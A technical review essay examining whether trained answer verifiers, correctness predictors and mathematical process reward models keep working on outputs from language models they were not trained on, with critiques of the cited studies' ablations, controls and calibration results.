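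The training models included Gemma-2B, so Qwen was the only unseen family. This makes the test easier in most ways, but it also helps show whether the verifier judged answers by the style of the model family. Gemma-2B scored 0.246 and Gemma-9B 0.745, so a verifier that had learned to associate Gemma's style with Gemma-2B's low accuracy would have rejected many of Gemma-9B's correct values, lowering the F1. The small drop in F1 suggests that this didn't happen much.

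But the verifier had few model-specific habits to recognise. Cleaning removes the code fences, surrounding prose, capitalisation of field names and faulty punctuation that would most easily identify a model. Only six short values remain, though models may still differ in how readily they return null or in whether they write "Canon R5" or "Canon EOS R5".

The right values are also mostly the same whichever model extracts them. If Gemma-9B and Mistral-7B both get all six fields right, the cleaned records are nearly or exactly identical, and the verifier can't treat them differently. So much of a left-out model's output is text the verifier has already seen from other models, and only the mistakes can be new. In mathematics, by contrast, two correct solutions rarely share their wording, so a verifier has to recognise correct reasoning in a form it hasn't seen.

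Two smaller problems make the exact sizes of the drops uncertain. Leaving out two models probably removes about a third of the labelled records, which may explain part of each drop. Kotte also reports no repeated training runs. With 37,346 test examples, the random choice of queries should change an F1 score by only about 0.003 either way, but retraining a neural network from a different random start can change it by more than that. Variation between training runs could therefore explain some or all of the 0.006 drop.

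### What the verifier needs to see

Kotte also trained one verifier that saw only the record and another that saw only the query.

| Input to the verifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Record only | 0.695 |
| Query only | 0.685 |
| Query and record | 0.890 |

Cleaning the outputs and always using Gemma-9B, without a verifier, would score 0.745, which is 0.050 higher than the record-only verifier. Kotte describes that verifier as a small gain because the paper compares all three verifiers with the raw baseline of 0.685.

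The query-only result is stranger because it exactly matches Gemma-9B's raw score. A verifier that sees only the query gets the same input for all six models, so it must assign the same probability to each model's value for a given field. No alternative can score higher than the base, so the policy can only keep the base's value or abstain. Keeping every value would score 0.745 on cleaned records, and tuning the thresholds should have found that option. Perhaps these two verifiers worked on raw outputs while the full one worked on cleaned outputs. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the query with the effect of cleaning.

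The query-only run also can't support Kotte's conclusion that routing provides no benefit. A router needs a separate prediction for each model, but this verifier made one prediction for all of them, so it couldn't have ranked one model above another even if the query had made the best choice obvious.

Still, the main finding of the ablations probably holds. The full verifier is 0.195 ahead of the record-only one, and cleaning adds only 0.060 to the best single model, so most of the remaining gap must come from seeing the query and the record together. This is consistent with the verifier checking whether the values match the text. It is also further evidence that the verifier doesn't rely on recognising which model wrote the record, since it could do that from the record alone.

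### Learning the task instead of the models

A verifier can check values against a text in two ways. It might have learned to recognize when a text supports an extracted value, which would also be useful for invoices and medical notes. Or it might have learned from a quarter of a million examples what a camera name, a lens and an aperture look like in these queries, in which case it could in effect extract the right value itself and compare the candidate with it. Both methods would work on records from any model, so the held-out runs can't show which one the verifier uses.

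A model of this kind can learn the task. *AutoSpecNER* (2026) covers a similar problem, extracting vehicle specifications from text. Four small BERT-type models, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached F1 scores of 82.9% to 90.1%, while large language models with two examples in the prompt reached 41.7% to 77.8%. The plain BERT model scored 87.3%. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), all nine main language models scored below the BERT baselines when given no examples.

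Labelled data from a single domain helps larger models as well. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) is about extracting merchant details from financial transactions. The best model without fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.758, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.966. It is therefore unsurprising that a small model with plenty of labels can outperform much larger ones at extraction.

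Kotte doesn't report the obvious control, which is training DistilBERT to extract the six fields directly. The data must have allowed this, because labelling a value as right or wrong requires knowing the true one. Kotte explains the choice of a verifier by saying that users of commercial models can't fine-tune them, which is true but doesn't apply to DistilBERT. If a directly trained DistilBERT reached about 0.89, the verifier would probably be doing the extraction itself, and the six language models would be unnecessary. A much lower score would mean that the verifier's accuracy depends on choosing among the models' values.

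It seems more likely that the verifier learned the task, given how much labelled data there was and how close it came to the oracle. Someone with one fixed extraction task could still add a new model to the pool without labelling its outputs. But the result gives little reason to expect a verifier for mathematics to work on new models, because learning that task would mean learning to solve the problems.

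### Moving to new kinds of document

Testing the verifier in another domain could separate the two explanations. A verifier that had only learned camera data should fail on invoices, while one that had learned to judge whether a text supports an answer should do reasonably well. Kotte tried the system on laptop specifications, drug doses and citations, but gives only examples, without measurements.

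*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to predict whether Gemini 3 Flash had extracted fields correctly from images of documents. A small vision-language model located each extracted value on the page, and the classifier used that model's internal activations and other features. The training data contained 75,469 fields from business documents. The classifier's AUROC was 0.940 on further documents from the same sources, 0.783 on registration forms for foreign agents, and 0.611, not far above chance, on a set of shareholder notices.

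Further training on a few labels from the new domain doesn't reliably help. When Harikrishnan and colleagues continued the training with 117 labelled fields from ten shareholder notices, the AUROC on other notices rose from 0.605 to 0.799. On the registration forms, training with 124 labelled fields lowered it from 0.841 to 0.745.

Harikrishnan and colleagues then replaced Gemini with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5 and found the same pattern: 0.956 on familiar kinds of document, 0.692 on the notices and 0.753 on the registration forms. They conclude that the classifier fails when the document type changes, not when the extractor does. This would support *PromptPort* if the classifier had trained only on Gemini's values, but they don't say whether they retrained it on Claude's. If they did, the result shows that the method works with either model, but not whether a classifier trained on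 one model's values works on the other's.

The drop was smaller in *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), which trained a classifier on 1,072 fields from invoices. The classifier's AUROC was 0.928 on other invoices and 0.858 on receipts, without retraining. It uses 40 features that don't depend much on the type of document, such as how legible the relevant part of the page is and whether two differently prompted extractions agree. That may be why its AUROC fell less, although the receipt figure is fairly rough because the receipts contained only about 94 wrong values. All of the values came from GPT-4o, and Kotte tested new models on only one kind of document, so neither study tested new documents and new models together.

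### Limits and newer models

Kotte lists the single domain and the restriction to English as limitations. The cleaning rules cover common format errors but may fail on unusual outputs. The thresholds maximise F1 on camera data, so retuning them for a new domain may require a small labelled set.

The choice of models is also dated. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 more recent models and found that they nearly always follow the requested format. GPT-5.4's outputs, for example, passed the format check 99.3% of the time. But on text, the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. For models like these, cleaning would add much less than it did for Qwen-7B, but a verifier would still have plenty of errors to find.

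It is unclear whether a verifier trained on older models would find the errors newer models make. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, argue that trained error detectors need retraining whenever new language models appear, because the new models make different errors that are harder to detect. They don't test this claim, and they work at Cleanlab, which developed a method that needs no training. The claim is still plausible. On one of their datasets, which asks for personal details such as names and card numbers, five models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got 97% to 98% of the fields right, so the remaining errors are probably subtle.

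Kotte's results are evidence against a strong version of this claim, since the verifier worked on Gemma-9B after training only on less accurate models. But all six models are small, open, and of roughly the same generation. A harder test would train the verifier on mistakes made by models like StableLM and Gemma-2B, then measure how well it detects GPT-5's mistakes.

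## One correctness predictor trained on eight models' answers

Free-text answers are a harder test of transfer than camera records, because correct camera records are nearly identical. Xiao and colleagues trained one verifier on free-text answers from eight models and tested it on two others. It ranked the new models' answers about as well as verifiers trained on those models. This is decent evidence of transfer, but only one of the two models came from a new family. Much of the benefit of training on eight models also seems to come from learning which questions are hard, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same question.

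### How the predictor works

The generators answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU in their own words. The answers averaged 198 tokens, but some answers to mathematical questions exceeded 1,000. A language model with access to the answer key then labelled each answer right or wrong. Five of the eight generators were Qwen models (Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B). The others were Llama3.1-8B, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B.

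Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 labelled answers from each generator, or 80,000 in total. They gave it the generator's name, the question and the answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The cross-entropy loss applies only to the final "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score. The predictor doesn't write out any reasoning, so it scores an answer in about an eighth of a second.

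The researchers call this general predictor a Generalized Correctness Model. For comparison, they also trained eight specific predictors, each a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on one model's answers. Each test used about 3,500 questions that were in none of the predictors' training data.

"Accuracy" here means how often the predictor's yes or no matches the label. It can be misleading, because a predictor that always answers "yes" is 78.8% accurate on Gemma3-27B simply because that model gets 78.8% of the questions right. AUROC is more informative. All the AUROCs are within-model, because Xiao and colleagues tested on one generator's answers at a time.

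### Whether a model knows when it is right

If a model's own weights held information about whether its answers were right, a verifier built on Qwen would lack that information for Llama's answers, and sharing one verifier among many models would reduce accuracy. To test this, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's. The two models have the same number of layers and layer width, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. The table gives the AUROCs.

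| Model whose answers are in question | Input | Qwen2.5-72B predicts | Llama3-70B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. This is probably because Qwen has more knowledge of the right answers, which helps it check any model's answers. Gemma3-4B, fine-tuned to judge its own answers, did so with 68.7% accuracy, and Gemma3-27B, a larger model from the same family, also did better on those answers, with 83.1% accuracy.

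*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) had already reported that Mistral 7B predicted whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

The question-only rows are a cleaner test because the predictor has no answer to check. In these rows, Qwen led Llama by 0.031 at predicting Qwen's correctness but by only 0.006 at predicting Llama's, so each model did slightly better on itself than its general strength would suggest. Two pairs of smaller models show the same tendency. The average advantage a model has in predicting its own correctness is around 0.01, which is small enough to be noise.

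It may not be noise, though. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that the usual comparison hides self-knowledge because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models in their tests agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, and on those questions a sign that one model will succeed also predicts the other's success. They trained small classifiers to predict correctness from a model's internal activations after it read a question, then compared them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations predicted its correctness better than another model's did in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

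This choice of questions is somewhat unfair to the other model, since any sign of its own success points the wrong way. But it is equally unfair in mathematics, where no advantage appeared, so the advantage on factual questions is probably real. It is also small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the factual datasets when the larger Qwen-3-32B was added to the comparison. Even so, a selector can only gain on questions where the models disagree, and on those questions a verifier that reads only the text may be missing a little information.

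Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage for Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B after training. Xiao and colleagues limit their claim to the settings they tested. For building a verifier, it seems safe to conclude that a strong base model matters much more than matching the verifier to the generator.

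### One general predictor or eight specific ones

On MMLU, the general predictor had a higher AUROC than the specific one for every generator. Its AUROC averaged 0.866 against 0.825, and its accuracy averaged 82.9% against 80.7%. When both kinds of predictor were trained on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the general predictor's AUROC averaged 0.901 and the specific predictors' averaged 0.869. Repeating the training with a different random seed changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, so luck in training doesn't explain the general predictor's lead.

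More training explains part of it. Xiao and colleagues describe the data and training time as equal, which is true if one adds up all eight specific predictors. But the general predictor got eight times as many labels as any one of them, and eight times as many training steps. When Xiao and colleagues let both kinds train on until they stopped improving, the results for Llama3.1-8B were closer:

| AUROC on Llama3.1-8B | Normal training | Extended training |
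|---|---|---|
| Specific predictor | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| General predictor | 0.890 | 0.912 |

The lead shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. The specific predictor with extended training even did slightly better than the general predictor with normal training.

The rest of the lead could come from the variety of the generators or from the extra labels. Training a general predictor on 10,000 answers in total, 1,250 from each generator, would distinguish between these explanations, but Xiao and colleagues don't report doing this. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 labelled answers were almost as useful as 20,000 for their predictors, which suggests that the extra labels don't explain all of the remaining lead.

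### The two models left out of training

Xiao and colleagues held out two models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, from the general predictor's training. For each model, they compared the general predictor with one specific to that model. They also prompted each model to judge its own answers without fine-tuning.

| | Phi-3-mini: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
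| The model itself, untrained | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Specific predictor | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| General predictor | 0.800 | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

Qwen3-32B is a mild test of whether the predictor works on unfamiliar models, because half of the training answers came from older Qwen models and another eighth came from Qwen3-8B, which the predictor is also built on. Xiao and colleagues stress that Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model and that the predictor was never trained on answers from one. Qwen3-8B is from the same generation, though, so they presumably ran it with its reasoning mode off.

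Phi-3-mini is therefore the only model from an unseen family. On its answers, the general predictor, which had no Phi answers in training, beat a specific predictor trained on 10,000 of them by 0.023 in AUROC. That lead is smaller than the 0.037 that extended training added to the specific predictor for Llama3.1-8B, so a Phi predictor with the same extra training might well have come out ahead. It is safer to conclude that the general predictor was about as good as a specific one, which would still save whoever adds a model to the pool from having to label its answers.

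The table doesn't directly show whether the general predictor does worse on a model it wasn't trained on, because the general and specific predictors differ in more than their exposure to Phi. The eight models in the training data allow a rough estimate. On those, the general predictor's lead over the specific one ranged from 0.030 to 0.064 and averaged 0.041. The lead was 0.023 on Phi-3-mini and 0.001 on Qwen3-32B, so leaving a model out of training may reduce the lead by about 0.02 to 0.04. Oddly, the reduction looks larger for Qwen3-32B, which has close relatives in the training data, but two held-out models are too few to tell whether that means anything. Retraining with Phi's answers included would measure the effect directly.

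*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests detectors for a related problem, marking the made-up parts of a text. The experiment used texts from six language models and left each one out of training in turn. AUROC averaged 0.808 on the left-out model, compared with 0.840 when no model was left out. It was lowest for GPT-4, at 0.781, perhaps because GPT-4 makes fewer and different errors. The average loss of about 0.03 is in line with the rough estimate for Xiao's predictor.

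The low calibration errors on the held-out models are also encouraging. If the predictor had mainly learned an average accuracy for each model name in its prompts, it would have had no average for Phi-3-mini and could easily have scored all of that model's answers too high or too low. Such a predictor might still have guessed well, though, by treating Phi-3-mini like the other small models.

### What the predictor learns from the question, the answer and the wording

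To find out where the predictive power comes from, Xiao and colleagues trained versions with less input. One gets only the question and the generator's name. Another also gets the letter of the chosen option, and the full version gets the whole answer. These are the results for Llama3.1-8B, which is right on about 66% of MMLU questions:

| Input | Accuracy, specific | Accuracy, general | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general |
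|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and letter | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.792 | 0.820 | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A predictor that sees only the question can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Adding the letter of the model's answer lets the predictor compare that choice with what it learned in training. The full answer adds the model's wording and reasoning. Each addition improves the predictions of both predictors.

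Xiao and colleagues conclude that the use of knowledge transfers best between models, because adding the letter raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the specific predictor's by only 4. The AUROCs don't support this, since the letter raised them about equally, by 0.071 for the general predictor and 0.075 for the specific one. The general predictor's lead in AUROC is largest with the question alone, at 0.046, and shrinks to 0.042 with the letter and 0.033 with the full answer.

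So at least for Llama3.1-8B, the predictor seems to have learned from the eight models' answers mainly which questions are hard. This is plausible because models tend to fail on the same questions, and the general predictor gets eight labels per question while a specific predictor gets one. As with the code predictors that Campos and colleagues tested, knowing which questions are hard helps in deciding whether to trust an answer, but not in choosing among several answers to the same question.

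Kapoor and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each of the languages she speaks. Someone who recognises the language by its sound can look up her error rate without understanding a word. To see whether their predictor did the same, they replaced the answers in its training data with wrong options and kept the original labels. The labels no longer described the answers shown, so the predictor could learn only from the questions. It did surprisingly well, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers, which must therefore have judged the answers too.

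Some of this judging ability comes from the base model. Without fine-tuning, what appears to be the same Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.807 on Llama3.1-8B's answers, compared with 0.890 for the general predictor. On Gemma3-27B's answers, the AUROCs were 0.707 and 0.865, so the training helped considerably, especially on the stronger model.

The general predictor also does worse as generators get better. On MMLU its AUROC fell from 0.894 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.878, 0.844 and 0.840 for successively larger ones. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.944 for the smallest to 0.891 for the largest. This may be because an 8-billion-parameter predictor can often detect a small model's errors by answering the questions correctly itself, whereas a 72-billion-parameter model's errors tend to be on questions that the predictor can't answer either. That would be a limitation in a pool with one strong model,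 because a selector can beat the strong model only by detecting its errors.

A larger model can partly make up for the lack of training. Xiao and colleagues put five similar questions, with the generator's past answers and their labels, into the prompt of Qwen3-32B and asked for a probability of correctness. AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.862 on Llama3.1-8B and from 0.725 to 0.796 on Gemma3-27B. These scores are still below the general predictor's, and the method takes about 2.6 seconds per answer, roughly 20 times as long as the general predictor. The same examples didn't help Qwen3-8B.

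### Removing the generator's name

Xiao and colleagues also trained a version whose prompt contained only the question and the letter, without the generator's name. On Llama3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, still above the specific predictor's 74.5%. They take this as a sign that most of what the general predictor learned doesn't depend on the generator's identity.

AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the generator's name did little to improve the order of the scores. The name probably helped put them on the right side of 0.5, because without it the predictor can't adjust for Llama3.1-8B being weaker than most of the other generators. But the calibration error stayed at 0.034, which doesn't fit this explanation very well.

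Each answer in this version is a single letter, which has no style, so removing the model's name removes almost every trace of which model wrote it. This makes the test clean, but it doesn't settle the question for the full version, where the whole answer can still reveal the model.

The test also doesn't measure how much the model's name would matter when choosing among different models' answers. In a mixed pool, the name would mainly raise the scores of strong models' answers relative to those of weak ones, and an AUROC computed within each model doesn't capture that shift. Without the name, the letter-only predictor would give the same score to every model that chose B on a question, so it would in effect be answering the question itself.

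### Whether wording is a correctness cue or a model quirk

Using the full answer instead of only the letter raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the general predictor and 4.7 for the specific one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". But an answer of 198 tokens usually contains some reasoning as well. The gain could also come from detecting mistakes in that reasoning, which are direct evidence about correctness, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of phrasing.

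Hedging is a correctness cue if models generally hedge more when they are wrong, but it could also be the quirk of one model that hedges about everything. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that models use expressions of uncertainty consistently within one dataset but differently on another, so the confidence attached to a given phrase doesn't carry over. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the order of such phrases, from least to most confident, is fairly stable across tasks for most models, largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. The presence of a hedge is therefore probably a rough cue, and the exact phrase is less informative. Both results concern new datasets, though, and don't settle whether a hedge from Phi-3-mini means the same as one from Llama.

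The specific predictor gained more, which suggests that some of the useful wording is peculiar to Llama3.1-8B, since a predictor trained only on that model's answers can learn its wording more thoroughly. But the general predictor started from a higher level and had less room to improve.

Xiao and colleagues report results on the held-out models only for the full version. Running all three versions on Phi-3-mini would help settle the question. If the full answer still added three points over the letter, much of the useful wording would have to be common to different model families, whereas if it added nothing, the wording that helps on Llama would mostly be specific to particular families.

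### New questions instead of new models

Xiao and colleagues also changed the dataset while keeping the generators the same. They trained the general predictor on MMLU and tested it on Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA. These answers are shorter, and the questions have no answer options.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.155 |
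| Specific, trained on TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| General, trained on TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.905 | 0.029 |
| General, trained on MMLU | 0.828 | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same after recalibration | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The predictor trained on MMLU ranked the answers almost as well as the one trained on TriviaQA, but its scores no longer matched the rates of correct answers. Xiao and colleagues then used 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, to fit a smooth curve that converts each score into the rate of correct answers observed at that score. This reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and raised the accuracy to that of the specific predictor.

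The paper concludes that the predictor transfers better to new models than to new datasets. This is true of its calibration, since the calibration error was below 0.03 on both held-out models, but it isn't clearly true of its ranking. The ranking score fell by only 0.009 on the new dataset, which is less than the rough estimate of the drop on a new model.

TriviaQA may also be an easy test of transfer, because it covers general knowledge, as much of MMLU does. The hallucination detectors in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* did much worse on new datasets than on new models. Their AUROC was 0.808 on new models, but 0.744 when they moved from one collection of texts to another and 0.634 in the opposite direction. The document classifier in *VERDICT* also lost most of its power on unfamiliar kinds of document. A predictor that relies on knowledge of the subject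 should do well on new questions about familiar subjects and badly on questions about other subjects.

Training on both datasets together improved accuracy and AUROC on each. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was slightly higher than after training on TriviaQA alone.

### Choosing among answers and declining to answer

A poorly calibrated predictor can still choose well, since only the order of the scores matters for choosing. Recalibrating with a curve that always rises might change scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, but their order stays the same. This is also why the AUROC on TriviaQA stayed at 0.896.

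Whether to answer at all depends on the scores themselves. A user who wants to return only answers with at least an 85% chance of being right would accept a top answer scored 0.90 but reject one scored 0.80. An overconfident predictor will let through more errors than the user intended.

Calibration does matter for choosing among answers if the predictor overrates or underrates one model relative to the others. A single calibration curve for the whole pool can't correct that. Each model would need its own curve, and fitting one for a new model takes some labelled answers from it. The low calibration errors on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B suggest that separate curves might not be necessary on familiar kinds of question.

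Xiao and colleagues designed their predictor to be well calibrated, which made it somewhat less accurate. With the batch size of 16 that they used throughout, a predictor specific to Qwen2.5-7B was 79.2% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.025. With a batch size of 1, accuracy rose to 81.0%, but calibration error rose to 0.146. Someone who only wanted to choose among answers might prefer the smaller batch, but they would first have to check that it also improves the ranking.

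The paper's one practical test used the scores to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to return and which to withhold, while keeping errors to 5% of the returned answers. The general predictor allowed 30.0% more answers to be returned than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than the specific predictor did. Knowing which questions are hard helps a great deal in deciding which answers to withhold.

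Neither the paper nor its appendices test the predictor on choosing among several models' answers. Xiao and colleagues mention re-ranking answers as a possible use and cite the high AUROC as a reason to expect good results. But those AUROCs compare answers to different questions, and a score that does this well can be worse at comparing answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simpler score, the certainty with which a model picks each word, using several answers from the same model to each question. On average, for all five models tested, the score was better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was near chance at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

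The distinction also matters in practice. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) compared several confidence scores as weights in a vote among a model's answers. The score that best separated right from wrong answers to the same question also worked best in the vote, but the standard ways of evaluating confidence scores did not identify it.

Xiao's predictor should do better than chance at choosing among candidate answers, because it reads the answer as well as the question. The answer's letter and wording, which can differ between candidates, added a lot to its AUROC. It is unknown how much of the gap between the best single model and the oracle the predictor would recover. Measuring this would take little work, because all eight generators answered the same 3,500 test questions and the predictor has already scored their answers.

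## Mathematics: reward models applied to solutions from other models

Researchers usually test verifiers in mathematics by having them choose among answers to the same question, which Xiao and colleagues never did with their predictor. In most of these tests, one generator writes all the candidate solutions, so a verifier can't do well just by recognising which model wrote a solution or how hard the question is. Most verifiers beat a random pick on generators they weren't trained on, though some beat it only slightly and one did worse.

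### What changes with the generator

Papers on mathematics usually call the generator a policy model and distinguish two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution once. A process reward model, such as the one by Lightman and colleagues, scores every step, and its developers often use the lowest or last step score as the score for the solution.

A process reward model needs a label for each step of a solution. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate the labels instead. As *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, they cut a solution off after the step, have a model finish it several times, and use the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer as the label. The label therefore depends on which model finishes the solution. If a weak model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts and a strong one in 12, the same step gets a label of 0.25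 from the weak model and 0.75 from the strong one. A verifier trained on the weak model's labels may give a good step a low score only because the weak model couldn't continue from it. The survey notes that human labels don't tie a verifier to one model in this way.

Outcome reward models avoid this problem, but both kinds learn from particular models' solutions. A new generator's solutions can differ from those. They may be longer, which is a disadvantage even when a solution's score is its lowest step score rather than the product of its step scores, because the verifier has more chances to mark down a correct step. The steps may also look different, since some models put each calculation on its own line and others write whole paragraphs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives this variety as one reason steps are hard to define. *Retrieval-Augmented Process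 Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the whole problem "step OOD" (out-of-distribution) to distinguish it from unfamiliar questions.

Stronger models also make fewer errors, and different ones. To pick a correct answer from 64 solutions, the verifier must score a correct one above 62 wrong ones if only 2 are right, but above only 4 wrong ones if 60 are right.

### Reward models trained on weaker generators

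In late 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested what happens when the generator is stronger than the one behind the training data. They collected about 260,000 solutions from Mistral-MetaMath-7B, with 1.5 million step labels, and trained several reward models on them, all built on Llama-3.1-8B. One was an outcome model. The other three were process models that differed in how they turned 16 attempts to finish a solution into a label. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the "soft" label is 0.25 and the "hard" label is 1, because at least one attempt succeeded. The new method, ER-PRM, takes a value in between:

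$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} e^{\eta y_i}\Big)$$

Here *y* is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. When η is 2, as it is for the Mistral data, the label is 0.48.

The reward models then chose among solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on MATH-500, the 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues held out.

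| Solutions per problem | GSM8K, outcome model | GSM8K, ER-PRM | MATH-500, outcome model | MATH-500, ER-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 88.2 | 88.2 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| 16 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| 32 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| 64 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 53.4 | 57.0 |

The outcome model got worse between 32 and 64 solutions, and on GSM8K it ended up no better than a single sample. The process models did not show this decline. With 64 solutions, the soft version reached 90.5% on GSM8K and 55.4% on MATH-500, and the hard version reached 89.8% and 55.6%. Each figure appears to come from a single run. At 64 solutions, the outcome model and ER-PRM differ by 34 questions on GSM8K and 18 on MATH-500. These gaps are probably more than noise, especially since the pattern is the same on both sets.

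The outcome model worked on Mistral's own solutions. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.4% to 39.3%, only two points behind ER-PRM, and more solutions always helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained an outcome model on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and tested it on that same generator, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 51.5%. This is an imperfect control, because the Instruct and RL versions are different models, but it suggests that the drop came from the mismatch between the training data and the generator, not from DeepSeek's solutions being unusually hard to score.

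The process models also helped less with DeepSeek's solutions than with Mistral's. On MATH-500, ER-PRM added 11.9 points for Mistral and 6.0 for DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned only the weak model's behaviour, and so scores a step low if Mistral would have failed from there. DeepSeek also left less room for improvement, but without oracle accuracy for either generator, we can't tell how much of the smaller gain this explains.

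Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models on solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solves 66.2% of MATH-500 with a single sample. These reward models were trained on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct instead of Mistral, and none was an outcome model. ER-PRM reached 69.1% when choosing among four solutions and 70.5% among 16, then stayed level up to 64. With the soft-label and hard-label models, accuracy fell by about one percentage point between 16 and 64 solutions.

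Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same effect with more than 400 solutions, and it can occur without a new generator. A smaller ER-PRM model with 1 billion parameters fell from 37.0% with 16 solutions to 36.3% with 64, even though the solutions came from the same Mistral generator that supplied its training data. A drop with many samples therefore shows that the verifier is weak on those solutions, but not why.

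### A state-propagation model on six generators

A larger test from September 2026 nearly reverses the result about labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a process reward model that allows for errors which the generator later corrects. For each step *t*, the model estimates a probability α that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability β that it repairs a broken one. The probability *p* that the solution is valid after the step is

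$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

In one of their examples, the problem is to find values of an odd function that repeats every 2 units. After two correct steps, *p* is 0.992. The third step wrongly replaces f(3/2) with f(1/2), and the model gives this step a break probability of 0.895 and a repair probability of 0.011, so *p* falls to 0.104. The next step builds on the mistake, and *p* falls to 0.018. The value after the last step is the score for the whole solution.

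The step labels in the training data are a 20% sample of the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected on solutions from their GPT-4-based generator. The right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions come from the data for *AceMath*'s reward model, and Gan and colleagues don't name the generators that produced those solutions. They also didn't deliberately hold out any generator. The four test generators built on Qwen3 almost certainly produced none of the training data, because *AceMath* dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, but the two Llama models may have produced some. The verifier is itself built on Qwen3-4B, so it is still closely related to the four Qwen3 generators.

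Gan and colleagues drew 8 to 128 solutions from each generator for each MATH-500 problem and averaged the accuracy over five pool sizes. The table also shows a verifier trained only on the step labels, one trained only on right-or-wrong labels, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on much more step-level data.

| Generator | Single sample | Step labels only | Right-or-wrong labels only | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | State propagation |
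|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 43.6 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
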